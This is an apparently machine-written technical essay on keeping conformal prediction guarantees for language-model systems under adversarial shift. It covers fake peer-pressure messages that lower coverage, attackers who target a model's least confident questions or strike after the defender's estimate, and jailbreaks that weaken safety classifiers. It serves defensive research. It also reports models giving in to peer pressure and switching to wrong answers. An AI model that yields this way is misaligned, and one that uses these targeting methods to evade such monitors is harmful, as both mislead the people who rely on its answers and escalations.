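Hu and Su add that weights wouldn't help even an oracle who knew which questions the attacker would target, because attack status is not a function of the question. That reason doesn't fit their own attacker, who can rank questions by the model's confidence and target the lowest. The conclusion still holds, since targeting a question doesn't change how often people ask it. But the oracle could use the knowledge to set a separate threshold for each subject. Suppose half the questions are science and half are history, and the attacker pressures all the science questions and none of the history questions. Equal weights give a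 threshold of 0.90 and coverage of 85.5%. An oracle who also knew the effect of the pressure could use thresholds of 0.949 for science and 0.90 for history, which gives 90% coverage on both.

The defender can also treat the messages as part of the input and still give a guarantee about questions. If the prediction sets contain the true answer for 90% of incoming question-transcript pairs, they contain it for 90% of incoming questions.

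### Calibration data without messages

Hu and Su's defender couldn't reweight even with the transcript in the input, because the calibration data come from a model answering alone. Reweighting requires finite weights that average 1 over the calibration distribution (*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, 2026), but any attacked context would have infinite weight because it has zero probability under that distribution.

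Suppose 20% of test contexts are pressured but none of the calibration contexts are. Clean contexts make up 80% of the test data and all of the calibration data, so each calibration example gets a weight of 0.8. The weights average 0.8 instead of 1 because no calibration example represents the pressured contexts. If the defender rescales the weights to average 1, every weight becomes 1, which gives a threshold of 0.90 and coverage of 88.2%. Applying the weighted procedure strictly means returning a vacuous set for every pressured context. Both outcomes are the same whether or not the attacker adapts.

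The remedy is to calibrate on contexts that include messages. The defender can take questions with known answers, write hostile transcripts for them and record the scores. Hu and Su found that calibrating on pressured answers restored coverage to 90%, but they don't count this as a standard repair because the defender would have to know in advance which items the attacker will pressure, and could then drop them.

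That objection applies to a defender who wants a separate threshold for attacked questions. A single threshold doesn't require knowing which questions those are. In the running example, a threshold of 0.949 covers 90% of pressured contexts and 94.9% of clean ones, even if the defender can't tell them apart. The prediction sets that Yang and Jin construct work the same way, since the defender needs to know the source of each calibration example but not of the test case. As a result, clean contexts get larger sets. The defender's transcripts also have to be at least as harmful as the attacker's.

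A few pressured contexts in the calibration data are not enough for good precision. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, note that reweighting a limited sample leads to large estimation errors when the sample differs greatly from the target, and propose a minimax method instead, which minimises the worst-case loss. If 5% of 1,000 calibration contexts are pressured and the defender reweights for a test set in which all of them are, each pressured context gets a weight of 20 and each clean one gets zero. Coverage then depends on only about 50 examples, and it varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. With 1,000 pressured contexts, the standard deviation would be about one point.

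### An attacker who moves after the estimate

Once the calibration data contain both pressured and unpressured contexts, the timing of the attack is the only remaining obstacle to reweighting. A defender who weights for a 20% share of pressured contexts gets only 83.8% coverage if the attacker waits until the defender has estimated that share and then pressures every context.

An attacker could also schedule this change in advance, without observing the defender. Coverage would fall by the same amount, but a test distribution would have existed all along, and the defender would have sampled the wrong week. When the attacker's choice depends on the estimate, each estimate leads to its own test distribution, so the defender can't sample the right one beforehand. Only this part of Hu and Su's argument requires an adaptive attacker, and here they are right that estimation fails.

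An adaptive attacker can still leave the defender a distribution to weight toward. Suppose the defender weights for a share p of pressured contexts and the attacker responds by pressuring a share A(p). If A(p) = p for some p, the defender can weight for that share and the attacker's response will match it. The defender can solve for this share when the attacker follows a known response rule, such as losing interest as the threshold rises. An attacker who only wants to reduce coverage, and loses nothing by pressuring contexts, always responds with a share of 100%.

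| Share the defender weights for | Threshold | Coverage if the attacker then pressures every context |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 81.0% |
| 20% | 0.915 | 83.8% |
| 50% | 0.932 | 86.8% |
| 100% | 0.949 | 90.0% |

In the last row, the weighted threshold solves t² = 0.9, which gives t = √0.9, or about 0.949. A defender who plans for the worst case instead wants

(1 − p)t + pt² ≥ 0.9 for every share p between 0 and 1.

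The left-hand side is lowest at p = 1, so this defender also solves t² = 0.9 and gets the same threshold. If the attacker then pressures only some contexts, coverage is about 94.9% minus 4.9 points times the share of contexts pressured, so it never falls below 90%, even if the defender didn't anticipate that share.

### Least favourable distributions

In this example, the all-pressured distribution is the least favourable distribution, the one in the allowed set that makes it hardest for the defender to get a good guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, trace the concept to work by Abraham Wald in 1939 and Lehmann and Stein in 1948, and apply it to prediction sets. They treat a prediction set as the list of answers that a hypothesis test doesn't reject. Leaving out the true answer is then a false rejection, and a large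 set means the test has little power to reject wrong answers.

A defender can check whether a distribution is least favourable as follows.

1. Pick a candidate Q*, which may be a mixture of distributions in the allowed set.
2. Build the best rule for Q* alone, with coverage of exactly 1 − α.
3. Find the lowest coverage of that rule over the whole allowed set.

If the lowest coverage is also 1 − α, then Q* is least favourable, and no other rule valid for the whole allowed set produces smaller prediction sets by the chosen measure of size. In the running example, a 100% share passes this check, but a 50% share fails because its threshold of 0.932 gives only 86.8% coverage when the attacker pressures every context.

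Ordinary conformal prediction fits the same description, with an allowed set that contains every exchangeable distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas show that, given the n + 1 examples without their order, the least favourable distribution makes every ordering equally likely. The equal weights used in ordinary calibration are therefore already worst-case weights.

The search for Q* is a case of a more general problem. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) defines a distribution's generalised entropy as the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows that distribution. Under regularity conditions, finding the distribution with the highest entropy is the main step toward finding the best worst-case decision. For a defender who chooses a threshold, the quantity corresponding to entropy is the threshold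 they would need if they knew Q.

### When the order of moves doesn't matter

Let τ(Q) be the lowest threshold that gives coverage of at least 1 − α under Q. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can use τ(Q), so the attacker can force a threshold no higher than the largest τ(Q) in the allowed set. If the defender has to commit first, they need one threshold that works for every Q. Going first can never help the defender, and in many games it hurts. With a single threshold on a fixed score, it makes no difference at population level:

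max over Q in 𝒬 of τ(Q) = lowest t such that Cov(t, Q) ≥ 1 − α for every Q in 𝒬.

Coverage never falls as the threshold rises, so a threshold is valid for Q exactly when it is at least τ(Q). It is therefore valid for every Q in the allowed set exactly when it is at least the largest τ(Q). This argument needs no conditions on the allowed set, although if there is no largest τ(Q), the least upper bound takes its place.

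The equality can fail if the defender can change the score as well as the threshold, because the possible prediction sets are then no longer nested. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and the attacker can place it in either of two kinds of context that look the same to the defender. The true answer is A 95% of the time in one kind and B 95% of the time in the other. The defender must pick one set and return it every time. If the attacker commits to one kind and the defender knows which, a single answer is enough for 90% coverage. If the defender commits first, they need both answers, since either answer alone covers only 5% of cases in one of the two kinds.

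The gap disappears if the attacker can also commit to a mixture of the two kinds of context. When each kind appears half the time, A and B are equally likely, so even a defender who knows the mixture has to return both. This equal mixture is the least favourable one for the defender, although each kind of context is easy by itself.

A test distribution can be hard to prepare for without being the one that does the most damage to a given rule. As *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes, expected loss is linear in mixtures, so some pure source causes a fixed rule at least as much loss as any mixture does. For the set {A}, that source is the kind of context in which B is usually right.

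General minimax theorems require conditions that rule out gaps like this one. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) proves a version for training models. The loss must be continuous and convex in the model's parameters. The set of models and the allowed set of distributions must each be convex, meaning that the set contains all mixtures of its members, and compact, meaning roughly that it is bounded and contains its own limits. Under these conditions, the model with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest average loss under some distribution Q* in the allowed set. According to *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), the non-convex case is harder because a worst-case solution may not even be a local minimum of the weighted loss.

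Even when Q* exists, weighting toward it may not identify the robust rule. Suppose the defender in the example with answers A and B can return only one answer. Under the equal mixture, returning A, returning B and flipping a coin between them all give 50% coverage. If the attacker switches to one kind of context, only the coin flip still guarantees 50%, provided the attacker can't see the coin. *Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th kind* (2021) therefore looks for a saddle point, a distribution and a decision such that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. A single threshold on a fixed score avoids this problem because τ(Q*) is itself the robust threshold.

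The source weights that Yang and Jin use to find the smallest valid set at an input x come from the same duality. At least one source has a positive weight, and every source that does has coverage of exactly 1 − α at x. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a single mixture of the sources. The set consists of the answers with the highest probability density under that mixture, though borderline answers may need randomisation. Because the set's coverage under the mixture is also exactly 1 − α, it is the smallest valid set for the mixture alone, which makes the mixture least favourable at x. In the running example, all the weight falls on the pressured source, where coverage is exactly 90%.

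### An adversary who plays weights

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, describe a game in which the learner chooses a model and the adversary chooses weights for the training examples to make the model's loss as high as possible. The weights must average 1, and each is a sum of fixed non-negative functions with coefficients between 0 and a cap B. The set of possible weights is closed, convex and bounded, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the game has a minimax solution.

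In the running example, the fixed functions could indicate whether a context is clean or pressured. With 5% of calibration contexts pressured, a cap of 4 lets the adversary raise the share to 20%, which gives the threshold of 0.915. A cap of 20 lets the adversary pressure every context, which gives 0.949. The cap acts as a bound on the likelihood ratio, and planning for the worst case means choosing weights.

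Wen and colleagues also suggest using unlabelled test data, when available, by requiring the adversary's weights to match certain averages in those data. If 20% of the contexts in a sample are pressured and the defender imposes that share, the game reduces to ordinary reweighting, and the attacker can again change the share after the sample is taken.

The adversary in this game can only change the proportions of examples that the defender already has. The solution therefore covers only the worst case among known attacks, and a new kind of message can be worse.

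### Attacks with no useful worst case

If the attacker can invent a context in which the true answer always scores 1, the highest possible score, the defender needs a threshold of 1, and every prediction set is vacuous because it contains every possible answer. Minimax theory still applies, so the defender still has a distribution to weight against, the least favourable one, in which every true answer scores 1. Weighting against it produces the same vacuous sets as planning for the worst case.

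In other cases there is no least favourable distribution. Suppose the attacker can keep making messages more persuasive, so that the share of true-answer scores at or below t can be tᵐ for any whole number m. For 90% coverage, a defender who knows m needs a threshold of 0.9 to the power 1/m, which is 0.949 for m = 2, 0.990 for m = 10 and 0.999 for m = 100. Only a threshold of 1 works for every m. If the attacker doubles the m the defender prepared for, coverage falls to 81%.

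Hu and Su's claim is literally true of this attacker, because for every distribution the defender weights toward, there is a harsher one. The allowed set isn't compact, since the scores approach 1 as m grows but no single m makes them all equal 1. Adding the limiting distribution, where every score is 1, restores a least favourable distribution, but it is the useless one from before. Capping m gives a useful one. If the most persuasive message the attacker can produce has m = 3, the threshold is 0.965.

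Whether real attackers face such a cap is an empirical question that minimax theory can't settle. In Hu and Su's experiments, sets calibrated for 90% coverage still contained the true answer 74% of the time when all peers gave the same wrong answer, so those messages were far from the extreme case. But testing one kind of message doesn't bound the effect of others. A defender who can restrict the messages, for example by allowing peers to send only an option letter, doesn't have to rely on such tests.

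A single least favourable distribution also requires the defender to stop adjusting the threshold. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* (2018) shows that when a test collects data one observation at a time, the least favourable distributions depend on the test's policy and the history so far. The attack on adaptive conformal inference that alternates easy and hard questions is similar, because the attacker's best next question depends on the current error level. A defender who keeps updating the threshold therefore has to plan for a worst strategy instead of a worst distribution. The defender in Hu and Su's argument freezes the threshold before the attack, which makes the simpler analysis possible.

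### Choosing weights instead of estimating them

Spam-filtering researchers had much the same disagreement years earlier. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis consider test data from which an adversary or a fault has deleted features, such as telltale words. They argue that a classifier's designer can't anticipate which features will disappear. Because a model of random deletions may be wrong, they choose the classifier that performs best under the most harmful deletions.

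*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) instead allows the attacker's objective to differ from the exact opposite of the defender's. A spammer, for example, wants people to read the message and act on it, so garbled text that gets past the filter is of little use to the spammer. The paper gives conditions under which the game has a unique equilibrium. A defender who knew the attacker's objective could then weight toward the equilibrium distribution, which may be much milder than the worst case. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) applies the idea to senders who design email templates to get past filters.

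In both approaches, the test distribution comes from what the attacker can do or wants to do, not from a sample of what the attacker has done. Choosing the target distribution also lets the defender know the likelihood ratio exactly, because the defender sets both the share of calibration contexts to pressure and the target share. According to *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026), the weighted coverage guarantee requires a known ratio, and the case of an estimated one remains open.

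The guarantee then holds even with a small calibration sample and an attacker who can see the threshold. In the running example, the all-pressured distribution gives the lowest coverage at every threshold, so knowing the threshold doesn't help the attacker choose. Average coverage over calibration samples is therefore at least 90% whatever share the attacker picks. If different messages were worst at different thresholds, an attacker who saw the threshold could lower this average slightly.

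"Not a reweighting problem" is therefore correct if it means that a defender can't learn the right weights from the attacker's past conduct, which the attacker can make as misleading as they like. But weights still have a role, because the worst-case threshold in the running example is a weighted threshold, and its weights come from the allowed mixture that requires the highest threshold. Hu and Su allow for this when they list calibration on synthetic peer contexts and worst-case conditioning among the repairs worth testing.

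Past data remain useful for estimating whatever the attacker doesn't control. If honest users determine what share of questions concern science and the attacker controls only the messages, the defender can estimate that share from last month's traffic and still choose the message weights for the worst case.

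## What experiments show when inputs are manipulated after calibration

Hu and Su, who argue against reweighting, also measured how much coverage a frozen threshold loses when other agents' messages change a model's scores. They tested four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each option's score was one minus the probability the model gave it.

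Hu and Su recorded each model's probabilities when it answered alone, and again after it read short messages from six supposed peers. They calibrated on half of the solo answers with a 90% coverage target, tested on the other half of the questions, and averaged over 2,000 random splits. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. When the peers disagreed or all gave the right answer, it rose to about 94%.

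With a 95% target, unanimous wrong answers reduced coverage to 86.4%. With a 99% target, coverage did not fall, but only because the sets already contained nearly every option.

Hu and Su ran the experiment three times and report a spread of 0.3 points. Each run used the same questions and solo answers with newly drawn messages, so the spread shows only that the wording of the messages mattered little. A larger test with six models and seven types of task, in which coverage fell to 69.8%, is better evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to these questions.

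### One threshold for four models

The 73.9% figure uses a single threshold for all four models, and it conceals large differences between them.

| Model | Switched answer under pressure | Average fall in the right answer's probability | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 0.75 | 37.5% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 0.38 | 99.3% | 72% |
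| Mistral-7B | 31% | 0.23 | 68.4% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 0.15 | 90.6% | 90% |

Llama appears unaffected under the shared threshold only because that threshold is so loose. The other three models gave the right answer a probability below 0.001 on 12% to 21% of questions, so covering 90% of all cases meant keeping any option with a probability of about 0.0004 or more. Llama rarely gives the right answer a probability that low, even under pressure. With its own threshold, its coverage drops to 72%. Average coverage across the four models is about 74% with either shared or separate thresholds, so pooling the models doesn't cause the overall loss at the 90% target. Pooling does cause most of the loss at the 95% target, where separate thresholds bring Qwen and Mistral back to about 90% and 88%.

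High confidence did not protect models from pressure. Qwen and Gemma were about equally sure of the right answer when they answered alone, but under pressure Qwen's probability for it fell five times as far as Gemma's. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was more confident than any of the four, yet its coverage under pressure was only 63%. Hu and Su therefore recommend choosing between models by applying pressure and counting how often each one switches its answer. They propose using this count to rank models, but not as a cutoff below which a model is safe.

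### Answers that cross the threshold

A model under peer pressure can switch to its peers' answer while the right answer stays in its prediction set. Hu and Su count how often the right answer leaves the set under pressure and how often it enters. In their first run, 19.8% of right answers were in the set when the model answered alone but not under pressure, and 3.2% moved the other way, so coverage fell by 16.6 points.

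The same count explains why coverage rose when the peers disagreed. Only 2.0% of right answers then left the sets, while 6.1% entered.

Unanimous wrong answers from peers also brought in some right answers. Hu and Su's explanation is that the model was already confidently wrong on some questions. On those questions, pressure moved probability away from the model's own wrong answer, mostly to the peers' wrong answer but partly to the right one.

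Because of these crossings, the fall in coverage understates how many questions the attack has harmed.

### Recalibrating on pressured answers

Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and treated the result as one predictor. With the clean threshold, its coverage under pressure was 75.7%. Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90.0%. Recalibration lowered the probability an option needed to be included in the prediction set from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average set under pressure grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options.

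Larger sets send more questions to a human, because the system acts only when a set contains a single answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed this rule in *From Debate to Decision* for groups of language models that debate a question. Hu and Su report that the system decided 44.6% of questions without a human before the attack and 3.6% after recalibration, and conclude that recalibration works by giving up the system's autonomy.

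That comparison changes two things at once, and their own figures allow a fairer one.

| Threshold set on | Tested on | Decided without a human |
|---|---|---|
| Solo answers | Solo answers | 44.6% |
| Solo answers | Pressured answers | 9.2% |
| Pressured answers | Pressured answers | 3.6% |

Most of the fall came from the attack, which left more than one option plausible on most questions. Recalibration accounted for less than six points of the fall.

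Many of the decisions that recalibration handed to humans would have been wrong. Before recalibration, the combined predictor decided 9.2% of the roughly 150 test questions per split, or about 14. It switched from the right answer to a wrong one on about 64 questions, and for 12.1% of those, or about eight, the prediction set contained only the wrong answer. Recalibration cut that rate to 2.6%, or about two questions, and left about five decisions in total. So about six of the roughly eight decisions handed to humans would have been wrong answers induced by the attacker.

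The recalibrated threshold is less worthwhile when attacks are rare, because it also enlarges the prediction sets for clean questions. The system would then decide fewer than 44.6% of clean questions by itself.

Hu and Su describe their results as a defeat of the act-or-escalate rule, but they set its threshold differently from the original. Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each round of debate, using the models' answers in that round, which already reflect the influence of honest peers. At a 95% target, in 81.9% of the 586 cases where the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer, the set did not contain exactly one option, so the system would have asked a human. Invented peers would still make the test data differ from the calibration data, but Hu and Su's experiment doesn't measure how much coverage a threshold set on debates would lose.

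### What a 90% average can hide

With α = 0.1, a defender can meet the 90% coverage target exactly with prediction sets that cover none of the inputs in one tenth of the data and all of the inputs in the rest. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on the rest.

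Hu and Su's combined predictor comes close to this before any attack. The table groups questions by the probability the predictor gave to the right answer when there were no messages.

| Questions, from lowest to highest probability | Coverage alone | Coverage under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Second tenth | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next fifth | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next three tenths | 100% | 84.3% |
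| Highest three tenths | 100% | 97.3% |

Nearly all the misses that the 90% target permits fall in the lowest tenth of questions, so an attacker can add few misses there. The most vulnerable questions are those just above the threshold, where a modest fall in probability can exclude the right answer. Recalibration brought coverage in the second tenth back to 83.9%.

An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can't form these groups, but can rank questions by how confident the deployed system appears. Coverage on the least confident tenth was 92.2% before the attack, probably because a predictor with low confidence returns large sets. Pressure reduced it to 51.9%. Attackers who saw only the prediction sets, or who ranked questions with an unrelated model, reduced coverage almost as much on the tenth they chose. Pressure reduced coverage by only 14.3 points on a random tenth.

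Questions that a model is unsure about are good targets, perhaps because their right answers are often close to the threshold and because models also seem to give in more easily on them. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tested seven language models under pushback from a user and found that part of their tendency to give in grew with their uncertainty.

The attack lowered coverage by 40 points on the least confident tenth of the questions, which reduced overall coverage only from 90.1% to 86.0%. A defender would need to check outcomes on about 400 randomly chosen questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop with a 5% risk of a false alarm, but ten questions from the attacked tenth would be enough. To find that tenth, the defender can run the model without the peers' messages and rank the questions by its confidence, though this works less well if the attacker has ranked them differently.

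The subgroup figures are rough, because each tenth of the 150 test questions contains only 15 and coverage of the second tenth had a standard deviation of about 20 points across splits, with or without pressure. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because coverage of that group fell for each of the four models, by 10 to 51 points.

### Estimated weights on safety classifiers

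Hu and Su's test of weighted calibration used weights that all equal 1, so it does not show what happens when a defender estimates the weights from data.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reweighting on four classifiers that label prompts as harmless or harmful. The calibration data were 300 harmless prompts. The test prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks, paraphrases of harmful prompts, or an automated attack on one classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish calibration prompts from test prompts using the classifier's embedding of each prompt, a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers that represents the text. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

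The table shows how many points of coverage the shift cost and how many the weights recovered, with a 90% target.

| Classifier | Jailbreak collections: lost / regained | Paraphrases: lost / regained | Automated attack: lost / regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5 / 16.0 | 51.5 / 39.0 | 32.5 / 2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0 / 2.0 | 51.5 / 0.5 | −2.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.0 / 2.0 | 71.5 / 1.5 | 26.0 / 10.0 |
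| ShieldGemma | 22.5 / 7.5 | 72.5 / 0.5 | 44.5 / 6.0 |

For every classifier except DeBERTa, the regression perfectly separated the calibration prompts from the test data. It estimated essentially no chance that any calibration prompt came from the test data, so each one got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they had the same effect as no weighting. They also put the effective sample size at its maximum of 300, so the usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, was absent.

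Even the small recoveries in these rows are partly an artefact, because Leong gave each test prompt a weight of 1 instead of its estimated weight. With calibration weights of 0.1, this raises the level of the threshold from 90.3% to 93.0% regardless of the data.

The failure would have been obvious if the calculation had included the test prompt's own weight, as in Tibshirani and colleagues' method. A regression that separates the groups perfectly gives test prompts weights at or near the cap of 10. The share of the weight at infinity is then 10/(300 × 0.1 + 10), or 25%, which exceeds α and makes every prediction set vacuous. Wang and Goel's correction for clipped weights would have led to the same result, because no finite threshold can make up the shortfall when weights average 0.1 instead of 1.

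Other papers describe this more visible form of the failure. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that weights estimated from text embeddings can become so unbalanced that the prediction set includes every possible output, especially with little calibration data. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), weighted calibration gave no answer on up to 76% of test points, even though the likelihood ratio existed and the method was valid in principle.

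### Why the weights collapsed

Leong attributes the collapse to the number of dimensions. With fewer prompts than dimensions, a linear rule can usually separate any two groups, even arbitrary ones. Leong checked this by splitting harmless prompts at random into two groups and fitting the same regression to Text-Moderation's embeddings. The regression labelled 94% of its training prompts correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum.

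Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on the jailbreak collections from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong measured the effect only on this shift. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both models collapsed again. Llama Guard's 88.5% is also based on an effective sample of about 20 prompts, and the coverage of an ordinary threshold set on 20 examples varies by about six points from one calibration sample to the next.

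Dimension explains only part of the collapse, since the random split affected 30% of the weights and the real shifts affected nearly all of them. The rest probably reflects a true difference between the groups, because every calibration prompt was harmless and every test prompt was labelled harmful. Safety classifiers are built to distinguish these two kinds of prompt, so their embeddings should separate them.

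This change in class composition also violates the covariate-shift assumption. Scores on harmless prompts show how well a classifier recognises harmless prompts, and reweighting them cannot establish how it scores harmful ones. When weights did raise coverage, it was by emphasising the harmless prompts that most resembled harmful ones. That may be a useful heuristic, but the coverage theorem doesn't apply to it. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. With only two labels, a method can raise coverage by returning both more often, and a set containing both gives a moderator no information.

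The experiment is good evidence that estimated weights can fail without warning, but it is weak evidence about how well correct weights would work. A better test would include harmful prompts in the calibration data and change only their wording or their share in the test data.

### Reweighting and recalibration on the same data

A later paper on network security, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026), compares the two repairs directly. Li used language models to sort network traffic records into five classes, such as normal traffic and types of attack. An intruder can alter some features of a record, such as the number of packets sent, but not others. Li changed the alterable features at random and measured coverage against a 95% target, using 300 calibration records and 300 test records in each of three runs. The results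 below are for the smaller of two sizes of change.

| Data set | Clean threshold | Estimated weights | Recalibrated on altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Recalibration reached the target or came within half a point of it every time, and reweighting never did. With the larger change on RT-IoT2022, reweighting gave 16%, 73% and 64% coverage in the three runs. Li attributes this to clean and altered records barely overlapping, which gives a few calibration records almost all the weight.

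Weights that depend only on the features might also fail here because they can't correct for changes in what those features indicate. Li treats the alterations as a covariate shift, but changing a record's features while its label stays the same causes such a change. For example, if an intruder's traffic now has the packet counts of normal traffic, those counts are no longer a sign of normal traffic.

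Reweighting from clean data failed in this test even though the changes were random draws from a fixed distribution and nobody was adapting to the defender.

As in Hu and Su's study, recalibration led to larger prediction sets. On CIC-IDS-2018, the average set held 4.2 of the five classes, which is nearly useless. The model ranked the true class first for only about a third of the altered records, and recalibrating the threshold cannot improve that ranking. On HIKARI-2021, the true class was always among the model's top two, and the sets stayed close to one class in size.

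Li then let the attacker adapt to the model. For each record in CIC-IDS-2018, the attacker tried 20 random changes and used the model's score for the true class to pick the most harmful one. Recalibrated coverage fell from about 95% to 87% for a Llama model and to between 76% and 79% for a Qwen model. When the attacker had to rank the changes with a stand-in model, coverage stayed close to the target.

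Recalibration may still work against an attacker who can query the model. In this experiment, the defender calibrated on one random change per record, while the attacker picked the worst of 20. If the defender had run the same search on every calibration record, the calibration data would have matched the test data again and the ordinary guarantee would have held, though with even larger prediction sets. The result resembles what Qian and Xing found with images, where calibrating on one attack protected against others only if they were similar enough.

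Li's other defence bases the score only on features the intruder can't influence, directly or indirectly. On RT-IoT2022, the search attack cut the coverage of the unrestricted models from near the target to below 1%. The restricted models' input stayed exactly the same in all 180 attempted attacks, so their coverage couldn't change, even if the attacker had known the threshold. However, the restricted models were 7 to 14 points less accurate on clean traffic. Li identified the safe features by making random changes and noting what else changed, which could miss a rare dependence.

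### Defences still to be tried against an adapting attacker

Hu and Su, Leong, and Li did not test thresholds built for a ball of distributions, or thresholds that update as outcomes arrive, against an attacker who responds to them. Li also left out an attacker who knows the threshold. Other tests of these defences use shifts that don't respond to the defender. For example, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies a Lévy–Prokhorov set to images with added fog or motion blur. The prediction sets grew steeply with the local radius and more slowly with the share of points that could move anywhere. Skalse and colleagues ran their online method on adversarial prompts that predated the monitor.

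Hu and Su's figures allow some predictions about total variation and KL balls. Their attack lowered coverage by 16.1 points, so the pressured scores lie at a total variation distance of at least 0.161 from the clean ones. That exceeds α, so any total variation ball large enough to include the attack gives vacuous sets. For a KL ball, a fall from 90% to 73.9% requires a radius of at least 0.105, which means calibrating at 98.4% or higher. That is close to the 99% target at which Hu and Su's sets contained almost every option. Recalibration achieved the same coverage with an average of 3.1 options out of four but, unlike a ball, it required pressured data.

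Guarantees that hold over a ball of distributions also apply only to average coverage across all questions. With a total variation ball that allows for attacks on 5% of questions, coverage on the attacked questions could still be zero.

The same goes for adaptive conformal inference. After the attack on the tenth of questions on which the model is least confident, it would have to regain only four points of average coverage, which it could do largely by enlarging the sets for questions that weren't attacked. The method of Bastani and colleagues could track the questions the model is unsure about as a separate group. An attacker who noticed would presumably look for targets outside the tracked groups, and how much damage would still be possible is an open question.

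Hu and Su have released their data, which include each model's probabilities for the same questions with and without pressure. Researchers could therefore simulate an attacker that chooses in every round whether to apply pressure, based on everything the defender has done so far, without running the models again. This would test the effect of choosing targets and timing, but not of inventing more persuasive messages.
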